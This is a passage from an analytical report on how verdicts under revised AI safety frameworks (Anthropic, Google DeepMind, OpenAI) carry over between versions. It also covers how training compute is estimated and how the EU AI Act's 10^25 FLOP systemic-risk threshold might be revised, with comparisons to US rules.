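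"ASL-3" combines a verdict that a model needs ASL-3 protection with a verdict that Anthropic's security meets the standard. The edit made the second verdict easier to reach but didn't affect the first, which depends on capability thresholds that stayed the same. Security that met the standard in version 2.1 would also meet it in version 2.2, but security that meets it in version 2.2 might not have met it in version 2.1. Nobody had applied ASL-3 before the edit, so there was no earlier verdict to carry forward. However, someone who had studied version 2.1 in April could have assumed from the news in late May that the weights were protected against a rogue engineer with access to them, which the standard no longer required.

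Anthropic's verdict that Claude Opus 4 needed this protection was a precaution. The company had not established that the model reached the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule it out. It later described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not resolve the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

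### Anthropic's weapons categories

Version 2.2 had two weapons thresholds. CBRN-3 covered models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds, and CBRN-4 covered models that could help state programmes with moderate resources. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced them with thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to be catastrophic.

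The non-novel threshold in version 3.4 is close to CBRN-3 but narrower. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and it requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Because the new threshold is narrower, a model below CBRN-3 is also below it. A model that had reached CBRN-3 would need to be rechecked to see whether that verdict rested on chemical or biological evidence. For Claude Opus 4, the strongest verdict that can be entered in a crosswalk is still "not ruled out". This makes little practical difference, since Anthropic still commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for non-novel weapons.

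CBRN-4 and the novel-weapons threshold overlap only partly. Under CBRN-4, Anthropic asked whether a model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. The novel-weapons threshold, which Anthropic revised again in May 2026, concerns whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must also be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model might meet the old threshold by speeding up a state's existing programme but miss the new one because it couldn't replace such a specialist. An old verdict of "reached" or "not reached" doesn't carry over without a new test.

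A verdict on radiological or nuclear weapons has no counterpart in the new policy. The same is true of cyber operations, which version 2.2 listed under "ongoing assessment" without a threshold. Version 3.0 also added a category for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems, which has no earlier threshold verdict. Some earlier evidence exists, however, because Anthropic had committed at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 to write sabotage risk reports on its later, clearly more capable models.

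### Two research thresholds become one

Anthropic's thresholds for AI that does AI research have changed more often, and the differences are harder to see.

| Version | In force from | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | AI R&D-5: a model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" |
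| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic specifies that it means progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research |

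According to Williams and Freund, the single threshold in version 3.0 uses the measure that previously defined AI R&D-5. This change removed AI R&D-4, along with Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of a model that reached that threshold.

Even the surviving measure is hard to translate, as the numbers behind AI R&D-5 show. Effective scaling combines growth in training compute with improvements in methods. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, while better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35 times a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,000 times.

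Version 3.4 uses a different baseline. Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. In its example, the baseline is a 9-fold gain a year, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold (9²) gain a year.

If effective scaling multiplies by g in a year and the baseline is b, the rate of progress relative to the baseline is ln g / ln b. If g is 100, progress is about 1.3 times normal with a baseline of 35 (4.61 / 3.56) and about 2.1 times normal with a baseline of 9 (4.61 / 2.20). The same year of progress falls well short of double the normal rate with the first baseline but exceeds it with the second, so a translation depends on knowing the real baseline. These figures don't show that the threshold became easier to reach, because the 9 is only an example and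 Anthropic now measures progress in overall capabilities.

Version 3.4 also clarified that AI must accelerate overall progress to reach the threshold. If AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress dried up, so that the overall rate stayed constant, Anthropic would not count the threshold as reached. The detailed definition of AI R&D-5 instead used a rate of growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, with no separate test of whether AI had caused that growth.

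Anthropic would have considered AI R&D-5 reached if it had "observed or projected" the required growth, so a verdict could already be based on expected progress before 2026. Version 3.4 keeps this option with the wording "observe or expect".

### From "does not cross" to "met"

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Version 2.2 was still in force at the time, but version 3.0 abolished the threshold two weeks later.

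Part of the February verdict carries over. A model that cannot do the whole job of one entry-level researcher cannot replace Anthropic's entire research staff, so Claude Opus 4.6 does not meet the first condition in version 3.4. The verdict leaves the second condition open, because a company could double its rate of progress with models that do most of a researcher's work very quickly and leave the rest to people.

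Anthropic's first Risk Report, a type of document introduced with version 3.0, assessed the level of risk instead. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, the report argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research in any domain was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Even a well-supported risk level would not show whether a model had passed a threshold. A model can pass an early threshold and still pose little risk, for example because it is good at research but not yet good enough to cause a catastrophe.

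The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It almost certainly applies version 3.4, because its list of policy changes includes an updated research threshold and the use of "coverage dates", which that version introduced. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them.

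In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but anyone using it to translate the old verdict into a new capability level would have recorded a twofold speed-up as "not reached" when "not ruled out" was more accurate.

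METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) supports the second entry. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 2 November 2026, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, Anthropic described the threshold as one it "may imminently meet". On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for its planned sale of shares, the company stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.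 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that the last two statements, though apparently contradictory, can both be true because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Version 3.4 was probably still the policy in November, and the distinction between observed and expected progress matches its wording. The sequence of verdicts then looks like this:

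| Date in 2026 | Verdict | What Anthropic was judging | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Does not cross AI R&D-4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 |
| August | Research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Effect of AI on the company's research | 3.4 |
| 9 November | Not considered to have met the threshold, but uncertain | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Probably 3.4 |
| 10 November | Threshold met | Expected models and overall rate of progress | Probably 3.4 |

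The verdicts in the first and last rows differ in every term of V(s, e, r), so they don't show Anthropic's AI crossing a single line between February and November. The rule r changed from automating one job to doubling the rate of progress. The evidence e changed from an assessment of one model to a forecast. The last verdict has no single system s, because it concerns the company's research as a whole. Anthropic's models did become more capable over those nine months, but we can't tell from these two verdicts by how much.

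The missing system also makes it unclear which Risk Reports need outside review. Under version 3.4, a model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. A Risk Report that covers such a model must go to an outside reviewer if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The policy does not make clear whether a company-wide finding based on future models makes any present model "highly capable". Going by the system card alone, Claude Mythos 5.2 is not. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, but that decision does not settle whether any present model is "highly capable".

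### What METR's measurements add

The best outside evidence on whether progress had doubled is METR's other publication of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for it. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

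The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

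A threshold of 2 lies inside the confidence interval, so we can't tell from this measurement whether Anthropic had reached it. METR's comparison period also differs slightly from the policy's. Anthropic's engineers probably had some help from AI between March 2024 and October 2025. If that help was significant, progress without it would have been slower, and the true ratio would be higher than 1.9. But the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period of unaided progress, which could lower the ratio.

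The policy's condition on causes looks easier to meet. Version 3.4 requires only that it be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automated research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

The public evidence from November is not enough to apply the old AI R&D-5 threshold. That threshold concerned growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, while METR measured benchmark scores. Converting one into the other would require internal data on training, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not have produced a clear answer.

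### Google DeepMind's missing "2x"

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, from February 2025, a model reached the threshold if it could be used, or had been used, to accelerate AI progress substantially ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. Version 3.0, from September 2025, gives no figure. A model reaches the threshold if it has been used to accelerate AI development and progress has accelerated substantially "from historical rates".

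The 2x was only an example, but nothing else specified how much "substantially" meant. If AI progress ran at 1.5 times its earlier rate, most readers of version 2.0 would probably have said the threshold was still some way off, while readers of version 3.0 could reasonably argue that it had or had not been reached. The baseline also became vaguer, since "historical rates" could mean rates over the past three years or the past fifteen.

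Another edit narrowed the threshold. Version 2.0 required only that a model could be used to speed up research, whereas version 3.0 requires that somebody has actually used it that way. A very capable model that nobody has yet used for research could therefore reach the old threshold but not the new one. Together, the edits leave two categories that partly overlap, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

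Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the research threshold in version 2.0. Whether that verdict carries over to the revised threshold depends on how far below the old one the model was. If it could hardly speed up research at all, it is below any sensible reading of "substantially". If Google DeepMind thought it could speed up progress by half, the old verdict doesn't settle whether it reaches the new threshold. The company's tests measured performance on machine-learning tasks, which doesn't translate directly into a rate of progress for the whole field. The verdict probably carries over for a model of that generation, but assuming so would be much riskier for a later model nearer the threshold.

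### The completed crosswalk

The table below applies the method to the verdicts discussed above. "Not translatable" marks cases where the public record has too little information to choose a result.

| Old verdict | Rules applied | Closest new category | Result | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1: medium, biological and chemical weapons | 2023 framework | High, biological and chemical (April 2025) | Carries over as "below High" | Similar definition, but the baseline moved to 2021 |
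| OpenAI o1: medium, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2023 framework | None with a threshold | No counterpart | Category abolished |
| OpenAI o1: medium, persuasion | 2023 framework | None | No counterpart | Category abolished |
| OpenAI o1: low, cybersecurity | 2023 framework | High, cybersecurity | Carries over as "below High" | Wide margin |
| OpenAI o1: low, model autonomy | 2023 framework | High, AI self-improvement | Needs new testing | Definitions overlap only partly |
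| Claude Opus 4: CBRN-3 not ruled out | Anthropic 2.2 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons (3.4) | Carries over only as "not ruled out" | The old verdict was a precaution |
| Any Anthropic model: below CBRN-4 | Anthropic 2.1 or 2.2 | Novel chemical and biological weapons (3.4) | Needs new testing | Different threat model |
| Any Anthropic model: verdict on radiological or nuclear weapons | Anthropic 2.2 | None | No counterpart | Category abolished |
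| ASL-3 security standard met | Anthropic 2.2 | Same standard as worded in 2.1 (reading backwards) | Not translatable | 2.2 excludes more insiders |
| Claude Opus 4.6: does not cross AI R&D-4 | Anthropic 2.2 | Replacement of all research staff (3.4) | Carries over | New condition is stricter |
| Claude Opus 4.6: does not cross AI R&D-4 | Anthropic 2.2 | Doubled rate of progress (3.4) | Not translatable | Different quantity, and key evidence redacted |
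| Anthropic: research threshold met, November 2026 | Probably Anthropic 3.4 | AI R&D-4 or AI R&D-5 (reading backwards) | Not translatable | A forecast for the company, with no public measure of effective compute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: research threshold not reached | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Research acceleration (3.0) | Probably carries over; not translatable for a model near the threshold | "2x" removed and baseline left open |

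## Working out which models a new compute threshold covers

Applying a new compute threshold should be easier than translating between capability levels, because a reviewer can compare each model's training compute with the new figure and note the models whose status has changed. However, most compute figures available to outsiders are estimates, and some are poor. In the EU, exceeding the threshold also creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest.

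### Estimating training compute

The usual formula for a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

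A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. But if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.9 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. If the developer later reveals that it used only 7 trillion tokens, the estimate falls to 8.4 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies, but this is a change in the evidence rather than a reclassification.

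The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all 600 billion into the formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the threshold.

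The guidelines also describe a method based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on hardware with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is usually the hardest value for outsiders to estimate. If it were actually 30%, the result would be two fifths lower.

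Providers know all these quantities, so they can estimate compute much more accurately. They may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and the Commission expects them to document their assumptions. If a provider reports 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the 30% margin gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.3 × 10^25, all of it above the threshold. If it reports 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold, since the margin extends up to 1.17 × 10^25.

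Outsiders often have much less information. When a developer publishes too few details, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so it would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

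### What goes into the count

Two people with perfect records could still disagree about a model's compute if they counted different things. Under the guidelines, a provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

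Providers don't have to count the compute spent on evaluations, failed experiments or generating publicly accessible synthetic data. They can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. A small model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train is therefore below the threshold even if its parent took 5 × 10^25. If the parent's compute counted, the total would be 5.6 × 10^25 and the small model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

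The European Commission notes that this list of exclusions may change as technology develops. Such a change could reclassify many models even if the legal threshold stayed at 10^25, and a reviewer who checked only the threshold would miss it.

The Commission has already used guidance to raise a different compute threshold, the one for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Its working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but the final guidelines use 10^23. The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative. One model it still lists has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so it falls between the two thresholds. The threshold is only indicative, because a model's actual range of abilities can override it in either direction.

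A separate threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission, they become providers in their own right only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. For the model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

### From a compute figure to an EU verdict

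Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise the provider has to keep monitoring the model's compute, since later training could still take it over the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

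A provider can use its notification to argue that the model should not be in the category. It might present actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model will not match the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse it.

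A provider cannot argue that its model poses no systemic risk by pointing to safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing.

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission must show that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data and the number of registered users. The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold that a provider failed to report. In that case, the duties date back to when the model first met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine.

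A provider whose model the Commission has designated on those criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### When other models pull ahead

The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that the standard for high-impact capabilities can change, so an older model can drop below it without an amendment to the Act.

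GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It is now far behind the leading models, so it no longer fits the definition, but the presumption still applies because its compute is above 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines describe how a provider can contest the presumption at notification or ask for a reassessment after designation. They describe no similar request for a model that entered the category through the presumption and later fell behind. Such a model may therefore stay in the category until the Commission raises the threshold.

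Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turned systemic risk into a flexible and uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty about general-purpose models. The compute threshold makes the category more predictable, but only because it stays fixed when the most advanced models improve, and it then no longer matches the definition.

### The debate over 10^25

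The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It sets no deadline, and the Commission largely decides when a change has become necessary. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the purpose of updates as ensuring that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". At the time, only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models.

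France asked for an update in a document dated 20 January 2025. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the government wanted new thresholds, criteria and indicators in place by 2 August, when the duties for model providers would start to apply.

The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a model that it said it had developed at a fraction of its competitors' costs. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier later told Pinsent Masons, for *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that many models had probably passed the threshold, but that DeepSeek had shown developers could also reach the frontier with less compute. The first development is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. Regnier said that the threshold should be adjusted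 over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also had doubts about the threshold. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They thought 10^25 might have been appropriate when the Act passed but could soon be out of date. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that one of the chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, as did other experts. France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

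In October 2025, the Commission's research centre published *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes studies on how an update might work. In one, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular review periods, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold between reviews. Another proposed measuring capabilities directly, by combining scores on several benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge into one figure and comparing it with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. This would cover a capable model trained with little compute, but the regulator would have to replace the benchmarks whenever the best models all scored near the maximum.

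The review was still on the Commission's list of priorities in early 2026, but work on the criteria for systemic risk had moved down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

Official sources show no change to the threshold since then. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, still gives 10^25. The Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as "currently under review". There is no public sign of a later delegated act.

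The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentioned neither a change to the threshold nor any designated model. Anyone who wants to know which models a revision would affect therefore has to rely on outside estimates.

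### Which models would leave at 10^26

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, is the simplest change to test. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch gives a compute figure for 25 of these and included the other eight based on their performance and their developers' resources. Only two of the figures are above 10^26 FLOP, those for xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26).

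The table below allows for these estimates being too high or too low by a factor of two, because a single cut-off would make them look more certain than they are.

| Epoch AI's estimate | Models | Effect of raising the threshold to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.8 × 10^25 | 9 | Outside afterwards, but might never have been above 10^25 |
| 2.1 to 5.0 × 10^25 | 12 | Move out |
| 5.2 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 | Could end up on either side |
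| 4.6 × 10^26 | 1 | Stays in |
| No figure | 8 | Unknown |

Only 12 of the 33 models would clearly change classification. A factor-of-two margin of error is too wide for some models, such as Llama 3.1-405B, for which Meta published enough detail to make a good estimate, and too narrow for some others. Epoch AI also found 22 models that were probably below 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out that they exceeded it. All 22 would almost certainly fall below a 10^26 threshold.

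This list helps explain France's interest in a higher threshold. It includes two models from the French company Mistral, at an estimated 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, both well below 10^26.

### How the numbers are expected to grow

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

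They also forecast how many models a relative threshold would cover. This threshold would apply to models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year end | Total above 10^26 by year end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
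| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

On these figures, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would remove about 53 models and leave 24. By the end of 2028, 81 models would be above 10^26, slightly more than were above 10^25 two years earlier. The tenfold increase would therefore delay the growth in the number of covered models by about two years.

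The forecast has some support from past data. For 2020 to 2023, all the actual counts fell within its 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because data from those years also went into building the forecast. For 2024, the median forecast was 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found.

The number of models subject to the EU's duties could be higher than these totals, because the forecast relies on a database of notable models that leaves out some less prominent ones, and it doesn't count modified versions. The number could also be lower, because some models will never be sold in the EU and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose.

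### A fixed threshold or a relative one

The last column of the table counts only the new models in each year, while the other two are running totals, so they cannot be compared directly. The relative threshold covers 14 to 16 new models a year, whereas the number of new models above 10^25 rises from roughly 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A regulator using a relative threshold could plan for a steady workload, although the intervals are wide.

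A relative threshold is also closer to the Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities, but it would make coverage harder to predict. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the model with the most training compute in Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a relative threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been in the category before Grok-3's release but not after, because of another company's training run.

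Kumar and Manning describe a version that reduces this problem, in which the regulator would set the threshold from the largest model at the start of a three-month period and apply it to every model trained in that period. Developers would then know the rule for the next few months, and earlier verdicts could stay in place. The regulator would still need a reliable figure for the largest training run, and the developer might not want to disclose that figure.

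The choice also depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the main worry is abilities that society has had no time to prepare for, the newest and largest models matter most, and a relative threshold makes sense. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help someone make a biological weapon, it remains dangerous after a competitor trains a model ten times larger. A relative threshold would then stop covering new models with that ability just as more developers became able to build them.

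### Compute thresholds in the United States

American rules have mostly used 10^26, ten times the EU figure, but with different additional conditions.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order on AI (October 2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None based on company size | Revoked in January 2025 |
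| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the duty to publish a safety framework | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | 10^26 operations | Compute costs above $100 million; separate rule for distilled models | Signed in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 |

The executive order required developers to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government. Its thresholds were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own. The Biden administration also used 10^26 to identify "controlled models" for export rules in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, as Kumar and Manning describe. The Trump administration abandoned that framework in May 2025.

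The model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but is below the general threshold in all of these American rules. Raising the EU figure to 10^26 would remove that difference, but the schemes would still not match. The EU lets a provider rebut the presumption with evidence about a model's abilities, and California's law has no equivalent. California's law also exempts companies with low revenue from the framework duty, however large their models, whereas the EU threshold applies to providers of any size.

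The RAISE Act as first passed also differed from the EU guidelines on distilled models. Under the Act, a model distilled from a frontier model could also be a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The EU guidelines don't count the parent model's compute toward the distilled model's total. A powerful distilled model that used little training compute of its own could therefore have been covered in New York but not by the EU presumption.

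The effect of a cost condition also changes as computing gets cheaper, even if the rule isn't amended. A training run of just over 10^26 operations may come to cost less than $100 million, so a rule that requires a model to meet both the compute and cost thresholds will cover fewer models of that size.

### What a higher EU threshold would change

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the provider of a model that left the category would no longer have the following duties for it, set out by the European Commission:

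- notifying the Commission of the model
- evaluating it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously)
- assessing and reducing systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control
- tracking and reporting serious incidents
- protecting the model and its infrastructure against theft and other attacks

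The safety chapter of the code of practice would no longer apply to the model either. If this was the provider's only systemic-risk model, the provider would no longer have to follow the chapter's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to keep a changelog. The provider would still need technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the model had a genuine open-source licence, it could qualify for exemptions from the first two requirements, which are not available to systemic-risk models.

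The legal case for raising the threshold is fairly strong. The category is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and a 10^25 threshold now covers many that don't. The code's safety duties were also designed for a small group of providers, and some may be out of proportion for a company whose best model is years behind.

The regulator's capacity is another reason. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff. The median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the threshold. If all 77 were on the EU market, each staff member would have about two to cover. With 24 models, the unit could examine each much more closely.

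The main argument against raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is that training keeps getting more efficient. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (July 2025) noted that 10^25 covered all the frontier models of the time. Regnier's comment about DeepSeek suggests that even this threshold could miss a model with frontier capabilities. A threshold of 10^26 would miss more such models, because a new model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be outside the presumption, although the current threshold covers weaker models from 2023 trained with the same compute.

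The Commission could designate such models individually, but raising the threshold would shift the burden of proof. The provider of a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP currently has to show that the model does not belong in the category, whereas after the change the Commission would have to show that it does, possibly without having been notified of the model. This weakens the capacity argument for raising the threshold, because a unit too small to supervise 77 models may also be too small to find the dangerous ones among the 53 that the higher threshold would exclude.

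Kumar and Manning suggest lighter requirements for less risky models, combined with more staff for the regulator. The EU could, for example, keep notification and basic testing at 10^25 FLOP and reserve the full set of duties for models above 10^26. The Commission would still hear about an unusually efficient model before its release, and a company like Mistral would have less to do. However, the Commission's power to amend the threshold doesn't obviously allow it to divide the duties, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to change the Act.

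## Checking which uses an amended high-risk list covers

A reviewer needs one figure for each model to apply a new compute threshold. The EU's high-risk category depends on wording instead, so the reviewer has to compare the text of the AI Act with the provider's description of its product.

### The two routes and the exemption

The product route covers lifts, toys, medical devices and other products regulated by the laws in Annex I, along with their safety components. It applies only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

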